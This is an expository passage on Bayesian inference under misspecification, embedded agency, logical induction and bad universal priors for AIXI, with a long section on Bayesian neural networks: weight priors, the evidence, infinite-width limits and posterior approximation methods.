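At η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and at η = 0 the learner keeps its prior. For the three equally likely coins after heads, heads, tails, the formula gives:

| Power η | 0.25 coin | 0.5 coin | 0.75 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.374 | 0.397 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.416 | 0.526 |

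Raising the likelihood to a power of 0.5 counts each toss as half a toss, and a power of 2 counts each toss twice. Some Bayesian neural networks predict better with a sharpened posterior, which researchers call cold, but the regression problem needs the opposite correction.

The best power η depends on the true process, so it must be learned from the data. The obvious Bayesian method is to choose the η whose predictive distribution has the lowest total log loss, but this tends to pick a value near 1 and doesn't fix the problem. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm uses a different score. For each candidate η, it goes through the examples in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier examples, and finds the expected log loss on the next example of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It then selects the η with the lowest total. Because this score doesn't use predictions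 that mix hypotheses, hypercompression can no longer give a bad posterior a low loss.

In the polynomial problem with 100 examples, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the main experiments it did slightly worse than ordinary updating when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. SafeBayes needed about twice as many examples when the model was wrong, which is about what a good method should need, because about half the examples in those experiments carry little information.

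These experiments use finite samples and finite sets of hypotheses, so they don't prove that Bayes' rule would keep failing forever with an unlimited set. Grünwald and John Langford had proved this kind of failure for a related but more artificial classification problem. The regression problem is also contrived, although Grünwald and van Ommen cite later work by De Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary updating on several real datasets.

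Tempering doesn't fix every kind of misspecification, as Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material. In the two-coin example, it multiplies the log-odds by η. With a fixed η of 0.1, the agent needs 100 times as many flips to become as certain as before, but it still becomes certain of something false. Adding hypotheses works better. If the agent also considers every chance of heads between 0.25 and 0.75, the problem disappears. The equivalent for the regression problem would be to allow noise of almost any shape, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

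### Agents smaller than their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world it is trying to understand can't rely on being able to add hypotheses to its model, as a statistician usually can. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to model himself because he is outside the game. AIXI is in the same position. Emmy lives inside her environment and is made of the same materials as everything else in it. A complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as large as she is and leave no room for anything else.

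If Emmy cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about her world, the true one can't be on her list, so her situation makes misspecification unavoidable. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this idea by treating the environment as a universal computer that also simulates the agent.

Demski and Garrabrant note that when the true environment is not among an agent's hypotheses, the regret bound still limits its log loss relative to those hypotheses. But the posterior can oscillate forever, as with the fair coin, and the agent may be miscalibrated, so that events it assigns a 75% probability happen half the time. Its estimates of averages and hidden quantities can be badly wrong, and it may fail to identify causes. These failures matter for an agent that has to act. Existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and whether it acts well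 otherwise is unknown.

Other agents make the difficulty worse. A map of an unfinished road cannot be accurate if the workers will look at it and then build the road somewhere else. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who try to predict each other face a similar problem, and if each simulates the other's reasoning, the simulations never end. Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting each player choose at random, with probability 1/3 for each move, but this gives the players a description of the world instead of explaining how they could learn it. An extension called reflective oracles lets agents give positive prior probability to one another's behaviour by answering at random in cases that would otherwise lead to paradox, but it requires unlimited computing power.

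Emmy can also have trouble evaluating her own actions. Suppose she can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't take the $10. To calculate the expected utility of taking it, she must divide the probability that she takes it and gets a given outcome by the probability that she takes it. Both are zero, so the expected utility is undefined.

Using proofs instead of probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. An agent might look for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", and take the $5 if it finds one in which x is larger, and the $10 otherwise. If it finds a proof that the $5 bill yields $5 and the $10 bill yields nothing, it takes the $5. This makes the sentence true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove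 "a proof of this sentence would make it true" can also prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the smaller bill.

### Logical omniscience and logical induction

A small agent could hold a correct hypothesis about a large world, since a short list of physical laws and a starting state might describe everything. Demski and Garrabrant accept this possibility, but the agent would still be unable to work out most of what its hypothesis implies. To update on an observation using Bayes' rule, the agent must know what probability each hypothesis gives to that observation, and finding out may take more computation than it has.

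This assumption is called logical omniscience. For example, the Bayesian norms require a credence of 0 or 1 that a particular binary digit of π is 1, even if nobody has calculated it, because the digit follows from the definition of π and so has the same value in every possibility. A credence of 0.5 seems sensible, but it violates this requirement and also leaves the agent open to a Dutch book, because anyone who then calculates the digit can offer the agent a bet that it is bound to lose.

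An agent can put a prior on mathematical statements too and update on each new proof, but if that prior is computable, it contains no correct hypothesis. This follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. The agent's probabilities may therefore swing wildly as proofs arrive.

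*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces omniscience with a weaker requirement. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A separate process keeps proving new statements, and the reasoner sets new prices each day. Traders are computer programs that place orders based on the prices. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss.

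Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "the nth decimal digit of π is 7" at 30 cents, and about a tenth of them turn out to be true. A simple program could sell a share in each one and gain an average of about 20 cents per share. Its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep such prices forever. If no efficient trader can find a better pattern in the digits, the prices must approach 10 cents. The reasoner doesn't need to know the digits in advance, and its probabilities can change through calculation alone, without new observations.

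This weakens the Dutch book test, since only traders with limited computing power count. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion. The algorithm considers a growing list of traders and each day searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing. They also prove that a logical inductor learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could check the statements one by one, and that it develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that, given enough computing time, a logical inductor can also learn from empirical data as a universal predictor does. However, the criterion only rules out unlimited profits over unlimited time, so prices can be bad for any finite period.

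### Bad universal priors

Changing the universal computer that defines Solomonoff's prior changes the bound on his predictor's total loss by only a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI, which uses the prior to choose actions, has no such guarantee.

The main construction, called the dogmatic prior, starts with a policy, which is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every history. Any policy that a computer can follow will work. The construction then defines an environment that behaves as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever departs from it. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary universal prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. It still gives every computable environment some probability,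 so it is a universal prior.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% confident that it will be punished for departing from the policy. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, any departure is worth less than 0.01, and the agent will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It will never learn that the punishment isn't real, because the two parts of its prior make identical predictions while it follows the policy, so no observation can shift weight between them. In a pure prediction task, this prior would add fewer than 8 bits to the total log loss, however long the data, but an agent that acts on it may lose reward forever.

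In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI follows that policy and earns 1/3 on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids this trap because possible later losses don't affect its choice. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, from taking any action.

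These results largely undermine the claim that AIXI is optimal regardless of its prior. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence averages a policy's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. With a different prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and doing nothing can score close to the maximum.

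The dogmatic prior is contrived, but researchers have so far failed to find a natural universal computer that would rule such priors out. One could require the chosen computer to need only a short translator to and from some reference computer, but then the choice of reference computer matters instead.

Forcing the agent to explore helps more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can satisfy one standard of long-run optimality by walking into a trap it can't leave, since all its actions there are equally good. A Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally without added exploration in one class of environments where every mistake is reversible,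 if its horizon is long enough.

### When any behaviour can count as Bayesian

Leike and Hutter also prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. So whatever a system does, there is a prior under which an ideal Bayesian agent would do the same. This is a problem for using "Bayesian" as a description, because a description that fits every possible behaviour gives no information about the system.

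An analyst can make an answer that appears to break Bayes' rule consistent with it by changing the assumed prior, likelihood or utility. For example, after seeing heads, heads, tails, a person gives the next toss a 0.70 chance of heads. If the person had started with three equally likely coins, with chances of heads of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, Bayes' rule would give 0.575. But it would give 0.70 if the person had started with a 78% belief in the 0.75 coin and a 22% belief in the fair coin. The analyst could also change the likelihood, by assuming the person thought the tail might be a misreading, or the utility, by assuming the person had a reason to exaggerate.

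Psychologists argued over this problem in the early 2010s, when Bayesian models of perception and reasoning had become popular. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) began one round of the debate. In it, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles without considering psychological or neural processes. In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), they asked researchers to separate advances in probabilistic mathematics from claims about the mind, and to combine rational analysis with an account of mechanism.

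Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that researchers could adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the data, and that Bayesian theories rarely predicted behaviour better than simpler alternatives. They wrote that if the results had been different, a different Bayesian model would have supported the same conclusion, that people are close to optimal. They accepted Bayesian statistics as a method but objected to using it as a theory of the brain. They found mathematical proofs that neurons could compute in a Bayesian way, but little or no evidence that neurons do.

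Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had confused a framework with the models built in it. Experiments can refute a particular model, with its prior and likelihood written down, but not a framework such as Bayesian modelling or the theory of evolution, which researchers judge by whether it keeps producing successful predictions. They added that other approaches have just as many adjustable parts and make them less explicit. They denied that Bayesian modellers usually aim to show that people are optimal or that people do Bayesian calculations in their heads. On their account, a model identifies the problem that a behaviour solves, much as aerodynamics explains the flight of birds without describing muscle and bone. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that, in practice, researchers still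 treat a model's success as evidence of optimality.

Both sides could accept that a Bayesian description is testable if its prior and likelihood come from something other than the behaviour it explains. In a study of everyday predictions, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum estimated the real distributions of various quantities, used these as priors, and derived the predictions people should make. A question can also state the prior and likelihood. Bowers and Davis describe a disease that affects 0.5% of patients and a test that detects 99.5% of cases but gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 33%. Doctors often do badly on such problems. In one study that Bowers and Davis cite, only 22% of general practitioners correctly estimated a low probability of disease after a positive test.

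When nobody can measure the prior, an analyst can estimate it from some of the behaviour and then predict the rest. The person who said 0.70 might have the prior of 78% and 22%. If so, the forecast should be 0.58 after three tails, and no run of tosses should take it below 0.5. Under this or any other prior over coins with fixed chances, the forecast should also be the same after tails, heads, heads as after heads, heads, tails. A person whose answers depend on the order of the tosses is therefore not updating any such prior by Bayes' rule.

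A successful prediction may not distinguish Bayes' rule from a simpler rule that gives similar answers, so Bowers and Davis wanted Bayesian models compared directly with non-Bayesian ones. Griffiths and colleagues replied that such comparisons were already common, and cited a study that tested Bayesian models against seven alternatives.

The same standard applies to artificial networks. Griffiths and colleagues mention that one can interpret a neural network's learning algorithm as a prior over its weights. If an analyst may choose that prior after seeing the trained network, the interpretation can hardly be proved wrong. It becomes a factual claim if the prior comes from elsewhere, for example from the random distribution engineers use to set the starting weights. For predictions within a prompt, the three-coin test meets the standard because the prompt gives the prior and likelihood.

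## Bayesian neural networks: a probability distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The engineer has to specify the prior before training, so it cannot be chosen to fit behaviour already seen. Much of the founding work dates from the early 1990s. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) used Bayes' rule to put error bars on a network's outputs and to compare networks of different designs. Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), addressed two difficulties: a prior over weights has no obvious relation to what anyone knows about the problem, and averaging over the posterior takes a great deal of computation.

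### From a loss to a posterior

Write w for the full list of weights. A common prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The likelihood comes from the loss. For a classifier, the total log loss on the training labels is already minus the logarithm of the likelihood. For a network that predicts numbers, the engineer usually assumes that each correct answer is the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Minus the log-likelihood is then the total squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Bayes' rule combines the two:

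p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To predict the answer y for a new input x, the engineer averages the forecasts of all weight settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the same calculation as the earlier coin forecast, but with an integral instead of a sum because weights vary continuously. For most networks nobody can calculate the integral exactly, so engineers approximate it, for example by averaging the predictions from a sample of weight settings.

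In the two-weight model, which predicts ax₁ + bx₂, the integral is easy. The only training example has input (1, 1) and answer 2. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The posterior is then a Gaussian centred on a = b = 0.8. The example reduces the variance of the sum a + b from 2 to 0.4, but it contains no information about the difference a − b, whose variance stays at 2. The posterior is therefore a long ridge, narrow in one direction and as wide as the prior in the other. For a new input (1, 0), the model predicts 0.8, with a variance of 0.6 due to uncertainty about the weights. For (1, −1), it predicts 0 with a variance of 2, the same as before training.

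### The peak and the average

Taking minus the logarithm of the posterior turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum:

−log p(w | D) = total loss + (1/2τ²) Σᵢ wᵢ² + constant

Engineers have long added a penalty like the second term to the loss to limit overfitting. They call it weight decay, because at each training step it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, interprets this quadratic penalty as a Gaussian prior. A network trained with weight decay until its loss stops falling is therefore at a peak of the posterior, though perhaps not the highest. In the two-weight model, training minimises (a + b − 2)² + (a² + b²)/2, which is lowest at (0.8, 0.8). Without the penalty, training maximises the likelihood alone, as if the prior were flat.

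In that model, the average prediction is the same as the prediction at the posterior's peak, because the output depends linearly on the weights, so averaging adds only the spread. With a classifier, averaging usually changes the prediction too. Suppose a network converts its output o into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵒ), and for some image the weights at the peak give an output of 3, or a probability of 0.95. If the posterior is spread evenly over weight settings with outputs of 0, 3 and 6, the predicted probabilities are 0.50, 0.95 and 0.998, which average 0.82. The average is less confident than the peak's prediction because the settings give different outputs.

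The peak can also be unrepresentative, with almost none of the probability close to it. If a network has a million weights, each with an independent posterior standard deviation of 0.01, a set of weights drawn from the posterior typically lies about 10 units from the peak.

Neal argues in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* that searching for a single best setting of the weights can lead to overfitting, and that averaging many networks drawn from the posterior avoids this without a separate validation set. Part of the benefit is guaranteed, because the squared error of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average squared error of the networks that contribute to it. The average may still predict worse than the network at the posterior's peak, since a typical draw may be worse than the peak. In the talk *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) compared averages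 with single draws at predicting whether a molecule produces a certain biological response, using a network with 17,457 parameters and 3,000 training examples. Averages over groups of up to 1,000 draws predicted better than single draws.

### Noise and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the process itself is noisy or because the forecaster does not know enough about it. Researchers often call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. According to Neal, one benefit of the Bayesian approach is that its predictions include both.

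A straight-line model shows the difference. It predicts c + wx, where c and w each have a prior variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. After training on four examples, two at x = −1 and two at x = 1, each weight has a posterior variance of 1/17, and uncertainty about the weights adds (1 + x²)/17 to the variance of a forecast at x.

| Input x | Variance from the weights | Variance from noise | Total |
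|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 5.94 | 0.25 | 6.19 |

Near the data, most of the uncertainty comes from noise. At x = 10, nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about the weights, because a small error in the slope causes a large error in the prediction that far from the data. A single fitted line would give a variance of 0.25 everywhere.

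More data reduces the variance that comes from the weights, but not the variance that comes from the noise. With 400 examples at the same two inputs, the weights contribute 0.06 at x = 10, while the noise still contributes 0.25. But this calculation assumes that the relationship is linear out to x = 10. If it bends beyond the data, the model is misspecified and the smaller variance badly understates the uncertainty.

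### The evidence and the Occam factor

The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(D), is called the evidence. It doesn't affect which weights are most probable within one network, but it can be used to compare networks. If two network designs are equally probable before the data arrive, the one with the higher evidence is more probable afterward.

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, explains how this comparison penalises unnecessary complexity. Suppose that a model has one weight, that its prior is spread evenly over a range of width Δ₀, and that the data narrow the plausible values to a range of width Δ. Then, approximately,

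evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × Δ/Δ₀

The ratio Δ/Δ₀ is called the Occam factor, after the principle that explanations shouldn't be needlessly complex. If the range shrinks from 10 to 0.1, the factor is 1/100. Adding such a weight to a network therefore raises the evidence only if it makes the data more than 100 times as likely under the best fit, which means cutting the total log loss by more than 4.6. Ten such weights would have to cut it by more than 46.

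This penalty on flexibility arises automatically because a model's probabilities for all possible data sets sum to 1. A flexible model spreads its probability over many data sets, so each gets less. A simple model that fits the data has the advantage because its probability is concentrated on fewer of them.

A weight that the data leave alone costs nothing, since its range is as wide afterwards as before and its Occam factor is 1. For this reason the number of weights is a poor guide to complexity. MacKay uses an effective number of parameters instead:

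γ = Σₐ λₐ / (λₐ + α)

Here α is 1/τ², and λₐ measures how sharply the data term of the loss curves in direction a. Each direction adds between 0 and 1 to γ, depending on how far the data determine it. In the two-weight model, the curvature is 4 in the direction that changes the sum and 0 in the direction that changes the difference, so γ is 4/5 + 0 = 0.8. We can also use γ to set the strength of weight decay from the training data. In MacKay's approximation, the most probable prior variance is the sum of the squared weights divided by γ.

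MacKay tested the evidence on a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. Networks with higher evidence tended to have lower test error, and the correlation was very strong. The networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest test error. The correlation was much weaker when all the weights had to decay at the same rate, which MacKay attributed to a prior poorly matched to the problem. MacKay acknowledged that no theory yet linked the evidence to test error.

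The evidence is also more sensitive to the prior than predictions are. In the example above, widening the prior range from 10 to 1,000 would cut the evidence by another factor of 100, but the posterior and its forecasts would hardly change. High evidence alone is not a reason to believe a model. MacKay illustrates this with the physicist E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which says that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be. Its evidence is enormous, but there are an immense number of similar hypotheses, so each should be given a tiny prior.

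### What a prior on weights means for functions

Few people have prior beliefs about individual weights in a network. *Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1994) argues that a prior on weights has no direct meaning and matters through the prior it implies over the functions the network computes. One can inspect this implied prior by repeatedly drawing weights from their prior and plotting the resulting functions.

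Neal (2012), in the lectures *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, does this for networks with one input and a single layer of 100 hidden units between the input and the output. Each unit adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum. The standard deviation of the weights from the input to the hidden units controls how wiggly the curves are, and the standard deviation of the hidden units' biases controls the range of inputs over which the wiggles occur. The weights from the hidden units to the output set the vertical scale, and the output's bias shifts the whole curve up or down. So we can express a belief about curves, for example that the output should change slowly with the input, as a statement about weights.

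Engineers rarely know in advance how wiggly the function should be, so they usually give the standard deviation of the weight prior its own prior, spread over several orders of magnitude, and let the data narrow it. If the weights from each input have a separate standard deviation, the model can also learn which inputs matter. When the posterior for one input's standard deviation moves close to zero, the network largely ignores that input.

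Neal's best-known result concerns very wide networks. The output of a network with N hidden units is

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x)

where c is the output's bias, hⱼ(x) is the value of hidden unit j, and vⱼ is its weight to the output. Under the prior, the terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution. If each vⱼ has variance ω²/N, the variance of the sum stays the same as N grows, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian. The argument also works for the outputs at several inputs taken together. In the limit, the values of the function at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and mathematicians call such a random function a Gaussian process. With means of zero, its covariances describe it completely:

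K(x, x′) = σ_c² + ω² E[h(x) h(x′)]

Here σ_c² is the prior variance of c, and E is the average over the random weights and bias of a single hidden unit.

With a Gaussian process, the Bayesian calculation can be done exactly. For example, with the covariance function exp(−(x − x′)²) and a single observation of 1 at x = 0 with noise variance 0.1, the prediction at x = 0 is 0.91, and the remaining variance of the function there is 0.09. At x = 1 the prediction is 0.33 with a variance of 0.88, and at x = 2 it is 0.02 with a variance of almost 1. As with the straight line, the uncertainty grows away from the data, but here it levels off at the prior variance of 1 once the observation is no longer informative.

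In *Computing with Infinite Networks*, Williams points out that Neal proved the limit exists but did not give the covariance function. Williams calculated it for certain priors and hidden units, which made it possible to predict with an infinitely wide network using only matrix arithmetic. The time required grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times as many examples take about a thousand times as long. Mathematicians have since proved similar limits for deep networks, convolutional networks (a design for images) and transformers (the design behind most language models).

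MacKay's framework can use the evidence to choose the number of hidden units, but Neal saw little reason to limit that number, since the function one needs is rarely a sum of only a few simple curves. With a suitably scaled prior, a wider network isn't a more complicated hypothesis, so extra units need not cause overfitting.

As N grows, however, each output weight vⱼ shrinks towards zero, and Neal notes that no single hidden unit then has any importance. The network can't learn a useful feature and represent it in one unit, and it can't share features between outputs. Neal's alternative is to draw the output weights from a distribution with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, so that a few weights stay large however wide the network is. No feasible method directly computes the posterior for an infinitely wide network with this prior, which gives engineers a reason to keep using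 finite networks.

Ordinary training also starts from random weights, so an untrained network is a draw from a prior over functions. For many network designs, that prior strongly favours simple functions.

### Billions of equivalent settings

Even for a small network, the posterior over weights is hard to picture because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose a network has one layer of 10 hidden units that use tanh, an S-shaped function for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of that unit leaves the network's output unchanged, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of flips. Reordering the units, together with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Almost every setting is therefore one of 1,024 × 3,628,800 ≈ 3.7 billion that compute exactly the same function,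 and with 100 units the number exceeds 10¹⁸⁸.

If the prior treats all units alike and is symmetric around zero, these copies have equal posterior probability, so each peak appears 3.7 billion times. The copies make identical predictions, so an algorithm doesn't need to visit them all. But as MacKay pointed out, an estimate of the evidence from the region around one peak has to be multiplied by the number of copies.

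The symmetry also explains why one must average predictions and not weights. For every setting of the weights in the posterior, there is an equally probable one with the signs of the weights into and out of a hidden unit flipped, so each of these weights averages exactly zero. A network with those average weights would give the same output for every input.

Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. Any other positive factor works too, so the equivalent settings form continuous curves. Under a Gaussian prior, the density varies along such a curve. For example, an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 have the same effect as two weights of 2, but their squares add up to 17 rather than 8. With a prior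 variance of 1, the pair of 2s has about 90 times the prior density.

### How surplus weights change the posterior

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, found that larger networks have less fragmented posteriors, even though they have more symmetries. Their simplest example is a linear network with M hidden units, which multiplies its input by u₁v₁ + … + u_M v_M. It has 2M weights but can learn only one slope. Suppose the true slope is 1. With a single hidden unit, u and v must multiply to about 1, so the posterior has two separate curved branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. With many units, each pair needs to supply only a small share of the slope, and the branches merge into a single round cloud centred near zero that looks much like the prior.

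In ReLU networks, surplus units create paths of equal probability through weight space. One unit can be split into two copies, with its weights multiplied by √ρ in one copy and √(1 − ρ) in the other, for any ρ between 0 and 1. The copies contribute shares ρ and 1 − ρ of the original unit's output, so the network computes the same function and the likelihood stays the same. The sum of the squared weights is also unchanged, so the Gaussian prior stays the same too.

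Kobialka and colleagues use the term prior conformity for the tendency of individual weights in a large network to keep roughly their prior distribution. In the two-weight model, the posterior was the same as the prior in one direction, a − b. A version with 100 weights and 100 inputs can be trained on a single example in which every input is 1 and the answer is 2. The variance of each weight then falls only from 1 to 0.99, but the variance of their sum falls from 100 to 0.5, and the model predicts 1.99 for the training input. The information lies in the correlations between weights, each only about −0.01, so looking at the weights separately would suggest that the model had learned almost nothing.

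Experiments with real networks show a similar pattern. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million samples from a single posterior, using as many as 10,000 chains. A chain is a random walk through the weights that, if it runs for long enough, visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. In small networks, the chains stayed in separate regions. In larger ones, the distributions of single weights became smoother and closer to the prior, mostly in the middle layers. The distributions in the first and last layers often kept several peaks or stayed tightly concentrated. On a dataset about aerofoils, the weights of a larger network still had an intricate pattern of correlations, so the data had shaped the posterior even though the distributions of single weights resembled the prior.

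These results suggest that the posterior is easier to approximate than its number of symmetries would imply. For a fully connected network on the aerofoil data and a convolutional network on small images of clothing, the averaged predictions stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains. Kobialka and colleagues conclude that sampling a useful approximation to the posterior is feasible. However, every chain could have missed important regions of the posterior even though the predictions stopped improving. The theory also mainly covers fully connected ReLU networks, and part of it applies only near the smallest-weight solutions.

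## Algorithms that approximate the posterior over weights

The integral behind a Bayesian network's forecast was easy in the two-weight model because the output depends linearly on the weights. In most networks it doesn't, and the integral has no known formula. Adding up every possible setting of the weights is also infeasible. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 11.2 million weights would have so many settings that the count would be more than three million digits long. The evidence p(D) is an integral over the same settings, so engineers can't calculate the exact posterior density of any single setting either.

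Researchers can calculate the prior times the likelihood for any setting of the weights. The evidence is the same for every setting, so it cancels when they take the ratio of the posterior at two settings. It also drops out of the gradient of the log posterior, which gives the direction in which the posterior rises fastest. Practical methods use only these ratios and gradients.

A toy posterior shows how the methods differ. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and the data roughly determine its size but not its sign. The posterior is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. For one new input, the network's output is w. The exact posterior for that output has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.25, of which 4 comes from the gap between the peaks and 0.25 from their widths.

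### Fitting one bell curve

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. The engineer trains with weight decay until the weights reach a peak of the posterior, ŵ, and then measures how sharply the log posterior curves there. A Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature stands in for the posterior:

p(w | D) ≈ N(ŵ, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at ŵ. In the toy example, training that starts to the right of zero ends at 2, where the curvature is 4. The approximation therefore has a variance of 1/4, which is correct for that peak, but it leaves out the other half of the probability.

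H has an entry for every pair of weights, which is about 125 trillion for 11.2 million weights. Engineers therefore need a cruder version of H for large models, as Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*. A common choice is to keep only the diagonal of H, which treats the weights as independent. In the earlier two-weight model, whose posterior is a long ridge, this wrongly cuts the variance of the forecast for the input (1, −1) from 2 to 0.67.

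Variational inference turns the whole problem into optimisation. The engineer picks a family of simple distributions, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches for the member q with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence to the posterior. Nobody can calculate that divergence directly, so the search maximises a substitute called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) = log p(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

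The engineer can estimate both terms of the first expression, one rewarding weights that fit the data and the other penalising departures from the prior. In the second expression, log p(D) doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO must lower the divergence from q to the posterior. At each step, the algorithm draws weights from q, computes the loss and its gradient, and adjusts the mean and standard deviation of every weight.

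In the toy example, a Gaussian that matches the right-hand peak has a divergence of 0.69. A wide Gaussian with the posterior's overall mean and variance has a divergence of 2.10, because it puts a lot of probability in the gap between the peaks, where the posterior has almost none. Variational inference therefore returns one peak as well. If the two distributions in the divergence were swapped, the wide Gaussian would have the lower divergence. On the two-weight ridge, independent Gaussians give the same overconfident 0.67 as the diagonal Laplace approximation. A richer family could cover both peaks, but the search then typically becomes hard, with no guarantee of finding the best member (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023, *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*).

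### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout was introduced to limit overfitting. It switches off a random share of the units at each training step, and engineers normally switch them all back on to make predictions. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on during prediction, running the same input through the network many times with different units off each time, and averaging the results. This requires training only one network. They interpreted the method as variational inference with an unusual family of distributions, in which the weights out of each unit are either all at their trained values or all zero.

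Suppose the dropout rate is 10% and training leaves the toy weight at 2 on average. Each pass then uses 0 with probability 0.1 and 2.22 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.67. This spread comes from the dropout rate and the size of the weight, so it would be the same even if ten times as much data had made the peak far narrower, unless the engineer retuned the rate.

A deep ensemble is simpler still. The engineer trains the same network several times from different random starts and averages the predictions. In the toy example, each run ends at −2 or at 2, so the ensemble can find both peaks but not their widths. Five runs have a 1 in 16 chance of all ending at the same peak.

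The share of runs that reach each peak also depends on the starting points, and needn't match that peak's share of the posterior probability. Suppose the right-hand peak were as high as the other but twice as wide, so it held two thirds of the probability. If the starting points were spread evenly between −4 and 4, about 57% of the runs would end at that peak.

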